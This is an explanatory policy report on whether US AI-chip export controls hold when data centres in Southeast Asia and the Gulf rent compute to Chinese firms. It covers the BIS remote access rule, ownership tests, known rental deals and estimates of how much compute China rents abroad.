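# Can compute controls hold when third countries host workloads for rival blocs?

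## Compute controls and the countries that host both sides

Compute is the processing power of advanced AI chips, whether its user owns the chips or rents time on them. Compute controls are government restrictions on who may obtain it. The most important ones are American. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US Commerce Department agency that runs export controls, requires a licence to send such chips to China or to a company with a Chinese parent, and it can refuse to grant one.

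A good deal of compute is now in countries that sell to both sides. Data centres in Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand and the Gulf states run American-designed chips for both American and Chinese customers. The controls are under the most strain in these countries because a Chinese company can use a chip there without it entering China.

### Why the United States controls chips, and how far its law extends

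Frontier training, the training of a model at or near the most capable level of its day, takes many thousands of advanced chips working together. An American company, Nvidia, designs most of these chips, so Washington can withhold them. This policy dates to October 2022 and aims to limit the compute that companies based in China can get for frontier models, military or civilian, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) lists the uses the agency fears, including weapons development, cyber-espionage and disinformation. (US government documents now write "Super Intelligence" or "SI" where others write AI.) Since January, when BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) took effect, officials have reviewed applications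 to sell certain chips to China case by case instead of presuming refusal.

Most advanced chips are made in Taiwan, so a server can reach Johor, the Malaysian state next to Singapore, without passing through the United States. US law still covers it through the foreign direct product rule, which applies American export regulations to a good made abroad if it is the direct product of certain US technology or software, or of a plant that depends on them. For advanced chips, the rule applies whatever the destination. The regulations also continue to apply after the first sale. A Malaysian owner may need an American licence to ship a server on to Thailand (a "reexport") or to hand it to another firm in Johor (an "in-country transfer"). Washington's main leverage over a foreign owner is its ability to block future shipments, since BIS can put a company on its Entity List, a trade blacklist, and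 so cut it off from American goods.

Without an ownership test, a Chinese firm could buy chips through an office in Singapore. Since November 2023, according to the law firm Greenberg Traurig's note *Enforcement Pause Has Limits*, BIS has required a licence for advanced chips going to any entity that is headquartered in Country Group D:5 or Macau, or whose ultimate parent is headquartered there, even if the entity itself is elsewhere. Country Group D:5 is the US list of arms-embargoed countries and includes China. The seller has to find out which company is the ultimate parent, meaning the one at the top of the ownership chain.

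### Owning, colocating and renting

In answers to exporters' questions in January 2025, BIS recognised that different parties may own a data centre, guard it, own the chips inside, control the logins and use the compute.

Compute controls are easiest to apply when a company runs its own chips in its own building, because the recipient of the chips is also their user. Under colocation, the company owns the servers but leases floor space, power and cooling from a data-centre operator, who may never learn what the machines compute. Noah Tan's *The Geopolitical Debates Over Controlling Cloud Compute* (Carnegie Endowment, 2026) cites forecasts that colocation will grow 42 percent faster in Southeast Asia than in the rest of the world over the next five to seven years. A customer who rents computing power has no hardware and buys hours of use from a cloud provider, usually through remote access.

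Export law applies to the movement of goods and software, and renting computing capacity moves neither. BIS took this view in a January 2009 advisory opinion, which concluded that selling computing capacity through a cloud fell outside its regulations, and reaffirmed it in 2014, as the law firm Wiley Rein recounts in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). So for years a Chinese company that needed a licence to buy a chip in Malaysia could rent the same chip there without one. BIS ended this with the remote access rule, in force since 19 November 2026, which requires a licence for data centres that supply significant compute to companies with a Chinese headquarters or parent.

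According to Noah Tan, defenders of the old arrangement argued that open rental kept foreign customers on American technology, may have given US intelligence a view of what Chinese developers were doing, and let Washington hold in reserve a restriction it could impose only once. They also argued that a clampdown would push hosts towards Chinese chips. Proponents of cloud controls answered that it makes no sense to ban the sale of a chip but allow the sale of the computing it does. Tan concluded that the United States would eventually have to restrict cloud access if it continued trying to keep frontier AI from China.

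### How compute leaks through a host

The crudest route is smuggling, in which a buyer in the host country orders servers, declares them for local use and sends them on to China. American law forbids this kind of diversion, which means moving a controlled item to a user or place that its licence or terms of sale do not allow, but the host country's law may not. Malaysia began requiring a permit to export, transship or transit high-performance US-origin AI chips only on 14 July 2025, according to the law firm Baker Botts. Singapore's authorities say they have no legal duty to enforce other countries' export controls, though they have accused three people of lying about where Nvidia servers would end up. The measures against smuggling are licensing, the seller's checks on the buyer, and end-use checks, in which officials visit to confirm that an item is where the buyer declared. Engineers are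 also working on location verification, which would confirm roughly where a chip is.

When a Chinese company's overseas subsidiary buys chips, they stay in the host country but are in Chinese hands. Such purchases have been unlawful without a licence since the November 2023 ownership test. Some doubt arose after May 2025, when BIS announced that it would not enforce its *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), a worldwide licensing scheme from the last days of the Biden administration. In guidance of 31 May 2026, BIS (2026) clarified that the ownership test predated that scheme and still applied. If anything stops this route, it is sellers identifying the beneficial owner, the person who owns or controls the buyer regardless of the name on the register. Rules requiring this check are called know-your-customer (KYC) rules.

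Earlier export controls left cloud rental open. Noah Tan's examples include INF Tech, a Shanghai start-up that trained AI systems on about 2,300 Nvidia chips in an Indonesian data centre, and Tan called such deals "perfectly legal". Wiley Rein reads the earlier law the same way. BIS may disagree, since Morrison Foerster found a series of contestable claims in the new rule about the legal status of past deployments that Chinese companies used remotely. The remote access rule is meant to control cloud rental but deliberately leaves some of it open. It requires a licence only above 12 million units of total processing performance (TPP), the US measure of chips' combined computing power, and it exempts the recommendation systems of shops and social networks. A customer who wants more computing power can also spread one training job over several data centres, which BIS has tried to address by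 counting the combined TPP of sites that work as one.

A variant puts an intermediary between the cloud and the real customer. The New York Times reported that Speedmatrix, a Malaysian company, ran Nvidia chips for the Chinese technology group Alibaba in a Johor data centre belonging to YTL, a Malaysian conglomerate (cited in Tan Ai Leng, 2026, *Malaysia to put data centres on alert over US-blacklisted firms*). Whether such a deal was lawful before November 2026 depends on whom the intermediary bought the chips for, which is hard to see from outside. It needed no licence if it bought them for its own business and rented them out, but the 2023 test arguably applied if it bought them on behalf of a Chinese company. The remote access rule makes this distinction matter less because it covers "direct or indirect access" to compute.

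Malaysian law gave the government little basis for acting against Speedmatrix. On 12 November 2026 the trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, said that the government had no plans to investigate, according to AsiaOne's *Malaysia weighs law to monitor data centre operations, chips use* (2026). If a firm buys chips for its own data centres, he said, "I cannot see what law that we need to use". Megaspeed, the Singapore company that owns Speedmatrix, said that it took its duties under US export law extremely seriously. On 24 November the United States blacklisted Megaspeed and six related entities, citing a significant risk of diversion, and Malaysia's trade ministry began telling data centres not to host, lease space to or serve any of the seven, as Mustaffa (2026) reported from Johor in *Sudden chill amid a boom*. Malaysia is now considering a law to monitor data centres and their chips.

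The remaining route is to carry the data abroad and train the model there, which requires no smuggled chips and no network link to China. *Chinese AI Companies Dodge U.S. Chip Curbs* (Huang and Lin, 2025), a Wall Street Journal report, describes the known case. In early March 2025 four engineers flew from Beijing to Malaysia, each with 15 hard drives in a suitcase. The drives held 80 terabytes of spreadsheets, images and video clips in total. The engineers' employer, an unnamed Chinese AI developer, had rented about 300 servers with advanced Nvidia chips at a Malaysian data centre. The engineers loaded the data, trained a model there and went home with several hundred gigabytes of results, including the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output.

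The company's engineers in China had spent more than eight weeks tuning the data sets and the training program, since large changes would be difficult once the drives had left. For an earlier job at the same data centre, in July 2024, the company had worked through a Singaporean subsidiary. Nvidia and its vendors then began auditing end users more strictly, and late that year the data centre asked the company to come back as a Malaysian entity, which both the company and the data centre thought might draw less scrutiny. The company registered one in Kuala Lumpur, with three Malaysian citizens as directors and an offshore holding company as parent. The engineers also split the drives among four suitcases to avoid suspicion at customs, having carried them in one the year before.

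Very little of this appears to have been illegal. After the report, Malaysia's trade ministry said it was checking for breaches of local law, but that servers with Nvidia chips were not controlled goods under the country's Strategic Trade Act, according to The Star's *Miti probes alleged breach involving Nvidia-powered AI chips* (2025). Operators were free in principle to rent to almost any client, as The Diplomat's *Can Malaysia Avoid Becoming a Loophole in the Global AI Ecosystem?* pointed out. The permit that Malaysia introduced a month later would not have changed the outcome, because it covers chips that leave or pass through the country, and these chips stayed in Malaysia. American law did not treat the company's rental of the chips as an export.

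Customs checks would not solve the problem either. Over a steady line of 100 megabits per second, 80 terabytes would take about 74 days to send, which explains the suitcases. But 500 gigabytes of results would take about 11 hours, so the trained model can be sent home over an ordinary connection. The only practical place to stop this route is the rental contract. The remote access rule applies there because it depends on who receives the compute, not where that customer's engineers are. A data centre that wants to comply still has to identify the real customer behind a Kuala Lumpur company with three local directors, and in this case the data centre had suggested the disguise.

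### Why the hosts serve both sides

Advanced data centres need land and a great deal of electricity, and Southeast Asia has offered both to investors from any country. *US chip curbs put South-east Asia's data centre ambitions to the test* (Wen, 2026) attributes part of the region's appeal to its professed neutrality, as its governments want business with both Washington and Beijing. The investment is large enough to shape policy. According to Mustaffa, data centres and cloud computing made up 35.2% of the investment that Malaysia approved in the first nine months of 2026, or RM123.5 billion across 86 projects. The United States was the country's largest foreign investor in that period, at about RM60 billion, followed by China and Singapore at around RM38 billion each.

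Malaysia is the main host in Southeast Asia. Its 117 data centres have a combined maximum demand of about 23,500 megawatts, but the country's working capacity in mid-2025 was about 1,300 megawatts. A former project manager told Mustaffa that operators reserve power far ahead of need, and that half of the reserved power is meant for Chinese clients. The same person expected that up to half of the region's signed future capacity might never be built because of the new American rules. The region's other large hosts are Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand. BIS now requires a licence to send advanced chips to any of these four countries, or to Brazil, unless the recipient is American-owned.

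To a data centre operator, customers from the rival blocs are nearly interchangeable. Huang and Lin describe a Beijing firm that took over a lease on 200 AI servers a data centre in Malaysia had first earmarked for an American cloud company. They also found a fund that lined up customers in China, Singapore and Indonesia, then bought hundreds of Nvidia servers to put in a Malaysian data centre. Such intermediaries are ordinary businesses, so the ones set up to hide a customer are harder to spot.

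The Gulf states sell the same things on a bigger scale. A state-backed campus in Abu Dhabi has a target of 5 gigawatts and the Saudi company Humain plans more than 6, according to the Saudi newspaper Al-Eqtisadiah's *مشروعات مراكز البيانات الخليجية تمضي قدماً رغم مخاطر الحرب* (2026). Nvidia has announced sales of hundreds of thousands of chips to Saudi Arabia, Qatar and the United Arab Emirates. Huawei, Alibaba and Tencent arrived earlier and have spent years building data centres and telecom networks in those three countries and Bahrain. Much of that equipment is still running, according to The Week's *How the Gulf has emerged the newest battleground in global AI race* (2026). The Gulf therefore adds to the main worry in Malaysia, which is Chinese customers using American chips, the worry that American chips will be housed in countries whose networks Chinese firms helped to build.

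A host country's neutrality has limits when one side supplies its chips. Two days after BIS released the new rule for public inspection, Johari told Malaysian operators to comply with it, as AsiaOne's *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules* (2026) reported.

### What it would mean for the controls to hold

People who argue about whether compute controls "hold" often have different tests in mind. Under the strictest, the controls hold only if nobody ever uses a chip without permission. Under another, they hold as long as no frontier training run succeeds on leaked compute. Under a third, they hold if the authorities find leaks in time to act on them.

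The strictest test is the least useful. No export control on a mass-produced good has kept every unit from prohibited buyers, and BIS does not try to, since it lets Chinese customers rent compute up to its threshold without a licence. Its stated aim is to undermine the ability of Chinese companies to train advanced models, so the second and third tests matter most. Under the second test, a few hundred chips in a Shenzhen warehouse are a violation but hardly a failure of the policy, while a dozen modest rentals that one company can join into a single large cluster may be a serious failure.

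Officials cannot recover smuggled chips once they arrive. A rented cluster stays in the host country, where its operator can cut off a customer in minutes. This can stop a training run in progress, but it cannot recover parameters the customer has already copied out.

The Malaysian case gives different results on the two tests. Nvidia's usual server holds eight chips, so 300 servers would hold about 2,400, about the same number as INF Tech used in Indonesia. Noah Tan judged that amount enough to fine-tune (adapt) an existing frontier model, but orders of magnitude too small to train a new one. So the rental probably did not produce a frontier model. On timing, the engineers were already back in China with the results when the story became public in June 2025, about three months after they had left China.

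## What the rules now require of host countries and data centres

If the four engineers with the suitcases rented the same 300 servers in Malaysia today, the data centre would almost certainly need an American licence to serve them. In early 2025 it apparently needed none. BIS made this change by attaching a condition to the chips, rather than by declaring that renting out a computer is an export. That choice explains much of what the rules now cover or miss.

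### How renting came under export law

An enquirer told BIS in October 2008 that a cloud provider cannot see which application a customer runs. BIS (2009) replied that cloud computing falls outside the export regulations, that a provider does not export the results a customer sends abroad, and that it need not ask a customer's nationality. Under the opinion, an American provider still needs a licence if it knows its service will directly help certain countries' missile programmes or anyone's chemical or biological weapons.

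The 2014 reaffirmation was narrower than its reputation suggests. BIS's *Advisory Opinion on Cloud-based Storefronts* (2014) dealt with online shops whose customers use software on the seller's server in the United States without downloading it. BIS found that this involved no export of software, though it might involve an export of technology. Neither letter addressed the practice that later mattered, shipping chips to a third country to rent them to a customer who could not buy them.

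The worldwide licensing in the *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* of January 2025 would have made the gap matter less. BIS also used the framework to introduce the first control on the weights, or trained parameters, of certain advanced closed models. The law firm Akin's *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule and Issues New Guidance* lists the framework's other provisions, including two kinds of approved status for data centres, universal and national. The Trump administration never enforced the framework.

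BIS qualified the old letters for the first time when it dropped the framework in May 2025. It warned in its *Policy Statement on Controls that May Apply to Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) that access to advanced chips for training AI models could help Chinese military intelligence or weapons programmes. A supplier might therefore need a licence to send chips to a cloud provider that trains models for Chinese-headquartered customers. However, as Wiley Rein explained in *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule*, the controls applied only where there was "knowledge" that the model would serve a military-intelligence use or weapons of mass destruction. So they did not cover a Chinese company training a commercial chatbot in Johor.

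BIS had dropped the framework by press release. On 12 May 2026 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, found in *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026) that the press release was a rule that BIS should have submitted to Congress. The law firm Pillsbury (2026) concluded that the framework remained legally in effect. On that view, exporters had spent a year shipping chips to Malaysia without licences that the law still required, relying on a promise not to enforce the framework.

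Nineteen days after the GAO decision, BIS's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) confirmed that the November 2023 ownership test still applied. Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026) explains that this had been in doubt because the framework had moved the test for the most powerful chips to another section of the regulations. A promise not to enforce the new section therefore seemed to suspend the old test too. In June, BIS's *Frequently Asked Questions about Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements* (2026) added that the guidance covers servers containing the chips as well as the chips.

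### The remote access rule, step by step

BIS released the remote access rule on 16 November as an interim final rule, so it took effect on publication three days later, and BIS is taking comments until 19 January 2027. The agency's press release, BIS (2026), attributes the text to the Treasury Department and the National Security Council, so the officials who have to interpret the rule may not be the ones who drafted it. A fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations remarked, "I have never seen a BIS rule that was not written by BIS" (Stan, 2026, *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*).

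Its core is a new section of the regulations, 744.24. Anyone who exports, reexports or transfers advanced chips needs a licence if they have "knowledge" that the chips will go into a data centre that gives significant compute to a company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in China, Macau or another D:5 country. The data centre can be anywhere abroad. BIS reviews applications case by case.

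In export law, "knowledge" includes being aware that something is highly probable, as well as being certain of it, and officials can infer it when someone deliberately avoids the facts. A supplier therefore cannot protect itself by not asking questions. If it asks sensible questions and is told a convincing lie, it has probably not broken the rule, so the quality of its customer checks matters a great deal.

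"Significant" means more than 12 million in total processing performance (TPP), or about 760 of Nvidia's H100 chips. The count covers a single data centre or several "linked" ones. Morrison Foerster describes linked data centres as facilities on a common network that share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole. The firm suggests that operators with several sites consider separating the compute that serves Chinese-headquartered customers from the rest.

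It seems unclear whether BIS adds up the chips rented to all the Chinese-headquartered customers in a data centre or counts each customer separately. It describes the restricted compute as going to "an entity" in one place and to "companies" in another. If it counts customers separately, one data centre could rent 700 H100s to each of five unrelated Chinese companies without a licence. It also seems unclear whether BIS adds up the chips that one customer rents from several unconnected suppliers. Linked data centres are defined by how the sites connect, so a company that rented 700 chips from each of five suppliers might stay under the limit unless it connected the sites itself.

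Under the new rule, a change of customer can be enough to require a licence, whereas export controls usually apply when a good changes hands or crosses a border. If a Thai operator buys chips to serve local banks, loses the banks and fills the space with a Chinese developer, it needs a licence once the developer's share exceeds the threshold, even though no server has moved. The same is true of an operator that had no part in the original purchase. An importer also cannot avoid the rule by building the chips into a foreign-made machine, because BIS has ruled out its usual exemption for foreign goods with only a little American content.

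Renting out compute is still not an export, and Wiley Rein observes that the rule narrows the position in BIS's 2009 letter without, on its face, overturning it entirely. BIS worked around that letter by attaching the licence requirement to what happens to the chips. A data centre without any American-controlled chips is therefore outside section 744.24. Chips that never leave the United States also seem to be outside it, since nobody has exported them. BIS describes its target as overseas data centres.

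Data centres that were already supplying significant compute to Chinese-headquartered companies have 90 days from 19 November, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence. The comment period closes four weeks before that deadline, so operators will probably have to apply under the present text, whatever BIS later changes. Those that carry on without a licence will "face future export restrictions", which could cut off their supply of new chips. That is a serious threat to a growing company, but less so to a data centre that has already bought all the chips it needs.

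BIS exempts commercial recommender systems because it considers them a lesser threat. Garekar (2026), in *Singapore studying new US rules on AI chip exports*, gives the shopping group Sea Limited and TikTok's local operations as examples of beneficiaries. But recommender systems and language models can run on the same chips, so an operator relying on the exemption has to know what the customer is running as well as who the customer is. The enquirer told BIS in 2008 that providers could not see what customers were running.

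The second half of the rule requires licences for the four Southeast Asian hosts and Brazil, including for transfers within each country. BIS justifies this by a higher-than-normal risk of diversion. The Commerce Secretary can add countries to the list. The Gulf states are not on it because the rule restores an older requirement that already covered them and the rest of country groups D:1 and D:4.

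Companies with their headquarters or ultimate parent in the United States are exempt from the five-country licence if the required reports are filed. Stan says the reports are monthly and the American company must file them, while Morrison Foerster says whoever ships or transfers the chips must do so. The exemption does not cover section 744.24, so Amazon could bring chips into Johor without a country licence but would need a licence to rent more than the threshold to Alibaba there.

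BIS has also threatened the host governments. It will watch for countries that "tolerate evasion" and may respond with import restrictions, new licence requirements or a lower status in the US export control system. It could also add individual companies to the Entity List. Import restrictions are the unusual measure, because they would punish a country's furniture or electronics exporters for the conduct of its data centre operators.

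### What an operator has to find out

BIS requires "robust due diligence" from data centres, foreign chip factories and chip exporters. They must find out whether anyone in a D:5 country or Macau owns or controls a customer, even indirectly. This search is wider than the licence test, which depends on where the customer or its ultimate parent has its headquarters. The search also covers Chinese investors who hold a minority stake or control the company by contract.

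BIS's summary of the rule sets out what operators must look for but leaves the method to them. It does not list the documents that would prove ownership or specify how often an operator must check again after signing a contract. It mentions no duty to monitor what customers run and no outside audit. An operator checking the Kuala Lumpur company from the suitcase case, which has three Malaysian directors and an offshore parent, could collect the company's registration papers, find no Chinese name and believe it had been diligent. A stricter operator would demand the parent's shareholder records and ask who was paying. Both could say they had complied, and nobody will know which standard BIS wants until it penalises someone or publishes more guidance.

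A company can also move its headquarters more easily than it can change its owners. A company that Chinese founders started in Beijing might move its head office to Singapore, and the data centre operator would then have to judge whether the move is real.

BIS was more concrete in January, when it set the conditions for selling certain chips to China itself. An independent laboratory must test every shipment, and total sales of a product to China and Macau may not exceed half of its sales to American customers (Federal Register, 2026). The recipient must also use "rigorous" know-your-customer procedures to prevent unauthorised remote access. An official can check the laboratory report and the sales ratio, but "rigorous" is about as vague a standard as "robust".

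Colocation also makes it unclear who is responsible. BIS requires the owner, the operator or any other party making the transfer to get a licence after a change of customer. In a Johor building, one company may own the servers, another may run the hall and a third may sell access to the end customer. Each has a commercial reason to assume that one of the others has done the check.

Operators also have to screen customers against the Entity List. In September 2025, BIS issued a rule that would have extended the restrictions on a listed company to its affiliates. It then suspended the rule for a year, and BIS's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls* (2026) prolongs the suspension to 10 January 2027. Until then, a subsidiary that BIS has not named does not automatically share its parent's restrictions, which helps to explain why the United States listed Megaspeed and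 six related entities individually. An operator who searches only for those seven names would miss any company the group has registered since.

### Whether the earlier rentals were legal

Garekar reports that, until 16 November, it was not illegal for the region's data centres to provide computing power to Alibaba, ByteDance or Tencent. Wiley Rein agrees, but the claims in the new rule that Morrison Foerster calls contestable suggest that BIS does not accept this in every case.

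The 2023 ownership test covers chips that are "for" an entity with a Chinese parent, and much of the ambiguity is in the word "for". On a narrow reading, it means chips that the entity will own or hold. On a broad reading, it also includes a server that a Malaysian company buys to run for Alibaba. BIS's description of the new control as "a logical extension of existing controls" supports the narrow reading, because a control that already covered this conduct would not need extending. The broad reading fits BIS's concern about intermediaries that buy on a Chinese company's behalf.

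In its May guidance, BIS told "bona fide" data centre operators that the guidance did not require them to stop using, storing or servicing advanced chips, "until further notice". Hogan Lovells' *BIS's New Enforcement Guidance Clarifies License Requirement for Exports* (2026) takes this to cover data centres that may have received chips without a valid licence. Baker McKenzie (2026) interprets it as partial relief from General Prohibition 10, which forbids knowingly dealing in unlawfully exported goods. The firm adds that BIS did not define "bona fide", a term that could cover several kinds of business in the industry, and advises operators to reassess their obligations whenever they take on customers or expand. The relief addresses the consequences of the ownership test, so it does not prove that the rentals were unlawful or protect anyone who arranged a purchase for a hidden Chinese buyer.

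An operator that applies for a licence to continue an existing service has to tell BIS that it has been supplying Chinese companies on a large scale. If the service was lawful, the application is only paperwork, but if BIS thinks it was unlawful, the operator has given it evidence of a breach. Crowell & Moring was already advising companies in June to consider voluntarily disclosing past breaches, and an operator with doubtful contracts now has until February to decide whether to do so.

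The Remote Access Security Act would settle BIS's future authority over remote access by adding it to the activities the agency may control. BIS would then no longer have to work through the movement and use of chips. The House of Representatives passed the bill by a large majority in January 2026, but it does not appear to have become law. When BIS set out its statutory powers in a notice of 9 November 2026, it listed exports, reexports and in-country transfers of items, but not remote access.

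### What host governments and Beijing require

An operator in Johor also has to obey Malaysian law, which requires much less. Under the 2025 permit, exporters of American AI chips must give the authorities 30 days' notice, but operators who rent out chips that stay in Malaysia do not have to. Two of the seven companies that the United States blacklisted in November, MSFusion and Speedmatrix, are Malaysian, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Malaysia advises data centers to cut links with US blacklisted firms*. When the government asked operators to cut ties with all seven, it was acting on a foreign blacklist and had not found that the two local firms had broken Malaysian law. The monitoring law under discussion would give the government a firmer basis for such requests.

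Singapore has separated its own law from American law more explicitly. In a joint statement that Garekar quotes, two ministries said that Singapore does not condone companies using their association with the country to get round other countries' export controls, and promised to act against those who break Singapore's laws. In practice this means prosecuting false declarations, since lying to a supplier about where servers will go is an offence in Singapore whatever the goods. Washington wants host countries to be vigilant, but they can hardly prove a false declaration to an American supplier without American records. Singapore's Ministry of Home Affairs has complained that the US Justice Department and the FBI did little to help despite repeated requests, particularly over the American server maker Super Micro.

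Chinese law may soon restrict the same data centres too. On 16 October 2026 China's commerce ministry proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, AsiaOne reported. The draft covers deploying restricted models overseas, but not foreigners' use of a Chinese model through a website, an app or a programming interface. It also exempts technology already made public through open-source releases or papers. Under such a rule, a Chinese company could serve Indonesian users from a data centre in China without a permit, but it might need one to install the same restricted model on servers in Jakarta. If those servers used American chips above the threshold, the deployment would need permission from both the American and Chinese governments.

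### The argument over renting

People who would rather let China rent chips than buy them point out that a provider can cut off a rented cluster, while nobody can recall a chip already in China. The provider can also see how many chips the customer uses, when and for how long. Renting brings in revenue and gives Chinese developers less reason to rewrite their software for domestic chips.

Opponents reply that threatening to cut off compute next year does not stop a company from training a model on it this year. The strength of this reply depends on how the customer uses the chips. A company that rents chips to answer its users' questions needs them every day, so losing them would hurt at once. A company that rents them for one training run needs them for only weeks or months, and after that needs only the file of parameters. The threat of a cutoff therefore gives the most leverage over everyday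 use, which worries Washington less than training does.

Observation has a similar weakness, because it works only if the provider chooses to look. For most of the period in question, BIS advised providers by letter that they need not ask a customer's nationality. The Malaysian data centre in the suitcase case knew who its customer was and suggested a better disguise. The argument for renting is much stronger when the provider is an American cloud company, which keeps detailed records and has to answer to a US court, than when it is a small intermediary set up to serve a single client. Defenders of renting who cite the American companies have to explain why the policy should also protect these intermediaries.

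The new rule leaves small rentals alone and requires a licence for large ones. BIS could in principle keep the benefits of renting by approving large rentals on condition that the provider reports on them, or it could refuse nearly all of them, which would amount to a ban. Its decisions on the applications due by 17 February will show which it intends.

Under the January policy, BIS considers sales of some advanced chips directly to China case by case. Supporters of renting can fairly ask why a Chinese company that may be allowed to own a chip in Shanghai should find it harder to rent one in Johor, where an operator could turn it off. The best answer is that the January policy covers only certain chips, while an offshore data centre may hold the newest. This justifies strict licensing of the newest chips, but it is a much weaker reason to count older ones towards the same threshold.

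### What compliance costs the hosts

Garekar expects a two-tier market in Singapore, with strict licensing for local and other non-American operators and exemptions for Amazon, Microsoft and Google. A Singaporean company that orders servers must wait for a licence that its exempt American competitors do not need, which gives the Americans an advantage with customers who want capacity quickly. Since the exemption depends on a company's ultimate parent, local operators have a reason to sell themselves to American companies. The Singapore government is talking to American officials about "trusted access" for the country's companies, which presumably means that vetted local operators could get similar treatment.

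The other large cost is lost business. If half of the power that Malaysian operators have reserved is meant for Chinese clients, as a former project manager told Mustaffa, the rule puts a good part of the expansion in doubt. Some of those clients' workloads may qualify as recommender systems or stay below the threshold. Other clients will wait for licences while their landlords keep paying for land and electricity connections. Operators that have never had a Chinese customer must still pay for ownership checks, because they must be able to prove they made them.

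Some hosts may conclude that it is simpler to buy Chinese chips, which would put a data centre beyond the reach of section 744.24 and let it serve Chinese customers freely. Garekar sees a tension here with Washington's wider technology diplomacy in the region. But switching has obstacles. In May 2025 BIS warned companies that using Huawei's Ascend chips could breach American export rules, because BIS presumes that Huawei used American technology to obtain them and had no licence. Beijing's draft list includes technology for computing clusters, so Chinese suppliers may need licences too. An operator that filled a hall with Ascend servers would also have trouble renting it to the American customers who make up the other half of the business.

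Host governments also weigh everything else they sell to the United States. A country breaks no American rule merely by allowing Chinese workloads to run on Chinese chips in its data centres, but doing so may make it harder to persuade Washington that it is not tolerating evasion elsewhere. The Gulf states have the most experience of keeping both suppliers, the United States and China, content, and they would lose the most if the United States asked them to choose.

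## How much compute has leaked, and how much a frontier model needs

Chinese companies probably rent more American compute abroad than smugglers have carried into China, though both estimates are uncertain enough that the reverse could be true. Most of the rental appears to have been lawful until November 2026.

Researchers compare chips in H100-equivalents, a chip's peak speed divided by that of Nvidia's H100. A B200, from Nvidia's newer Blackwell family, counts as roughly two and a half. The unit leaves out memory, which matters a great deal when a chip runs a model to answer users' questions. The H20, which Nvidia designed for the Chinese market, counts as only 0.15 of an H100, yet ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* argues that it may be better than the H100 for that work.

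### The largest known rentals

In March 2026 ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok, was preparing to use about 36,000 Nvidia B200 chips in Malaysia through a local cloud operator, Aolani. The order, for 500 racks of 72 chips, was worth more than $2.5 billion, whereas Aolani had previously run about $100 million of hardware. Nvidia said that it had no objection and that the deal complied with the export rules of the time, according to TechRepublic's *ByteDance’s $2.5B AI Chip Deal Tests US Export Controls* (2026), which relays a report by Tom's Hardware. The 36,000 chips are what Aolani planned to install, so the figure may overstate what ByteDance has used.

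Washington reportedly caps sales of the older H200 to China at 75,000 chips per customer (Cassia King, *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?*, 2026). The H200 is about as fast as the H100. The 36,000 B200s ByteDance would get from one Malaysian operator equal 82,000 to 90,000 H100s, which is more compute than it could buy directly under the cap.

Noah Tan describes a second deal, from December 2025, in which the Chinese technology group Tencent agreed to pay $1.2 billion for access to 15,000 B200s at a Japanese cloud provider. A third, much smaller deal covers INF Tech's 2,300 Blackwell chips in Indonesia. Together, the three deals cover 53,300 chips, or about 130,000 H100-equivalents, which is an eighth of the compute that ChinaTalk estimates China rents abroad. The evidence for the rest of that estimate is less complete.

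Some researchers measure data-centre capacity instead of counting chips. The economist Alicia Garcia Herrero (2026), in *ASEAN data center boom hit by US chip controls*, estimates that 32% of live data-centre capacity in Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand and Indonesia is linked to China through known owners and tenants. The share is above 45% in Malaysia and Thailand. If every unknown tenant were Chinese, the share across all four countries would be 63%. These percentages are not shares of AI compute, because a Chinese-owned data centre may be full of ordinary web servers.

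A very large training cluster can fit within a modest share of the region's capacity. A rack of 72 B200s draws roughly 120 kilowatts, so ByteDance's 500 racks would need about 60 megawatts before cooling, or about a twentieth of the 1,300 megawatts Malaysia had in operation in mid-2025.

### Estimating everything China rents

Cloud companies do not publish how much compute they rent to Chinese customers. ChinaTalk asked the four largest American providers and got nothing from any of them.

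King estimates upper and lower bounds on the compute China rents. The upper bound starts with the roughly 20 million H100-equivalents that chip companies sold from 2022 to the end of 2025. Excluding sales to China and to companies that do not offer cloud services leaves about 16 million. Excluding what American frontier laboratories use leaves about 11 million, and sorting through a residual group of Nvidia's customers lowers the figure to about 9 million. China could reach this number only by renting every commercially available chip in the world. The lower bound of 670,000 is the sum of the rentals that journalists have reported. King thinks the true figure is probably near the lower bound if the reports are accurate.

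ChinaTalk's estimate is about 1.03 million, with a 90% range of 600,000 to 1.8 million. Its analyst assigned a range to each known Chinese cluster abroad, added ranges for American, European and other Asian data centres based on tender documents and press reports, and then multiplied the result by a guessed factor to allow for clusters nobody has found. The largest uncertainty is a cluster in Johor that the American company Oracle built for ByteDance.

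Rented compute makes up 36% of the 2.8 million H100-equivalents that ChinaTalk estimates China can use. Domestic chips account for about 904,000, lawful imports for about 460,000 and smuggled chips for about 452,000. Garcia Herrero cites a lower estimate by the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, which puts rented compute at 23% of China's total in 2026 and perhaps 32% by 2027.

A second ChinaTalk analyst worked backwards from the compute that Chinese models would need and also reached about 2.8 million. The two analysts did not share numbers until they had finished, though the second says both could be wrong in ways that happen to cancel out. A reader pointed to a Chinese government speech that put the country's AI compute at 1.59 million petaflops at the end of 2025. If that refers to 16-bit operations, as Chinese totals usually do, it equals about 1.6 million H100s. ChinaTalk's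 three categories of chips physically in China total 1.8 million, which is close to that figure.

ChinaTalk doubts that Chinese companies can use the rented pool for large-scale training, because signals between China and the data centres are delayed. The same reader objected that this delay hardly matters for training, and thought China's own limits on sending user data abroad were probably the bigger obstacle. The point about delay seems right, because the chips in a training run have to exchange data quickly with one another, but the engineer who starts the run can be anywhere. Tan also reports that Alibaba and ByteDance have already trained their latest large language models on Nvidia chips in Southeast Asia.

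### Estimating what smugglers carried into China

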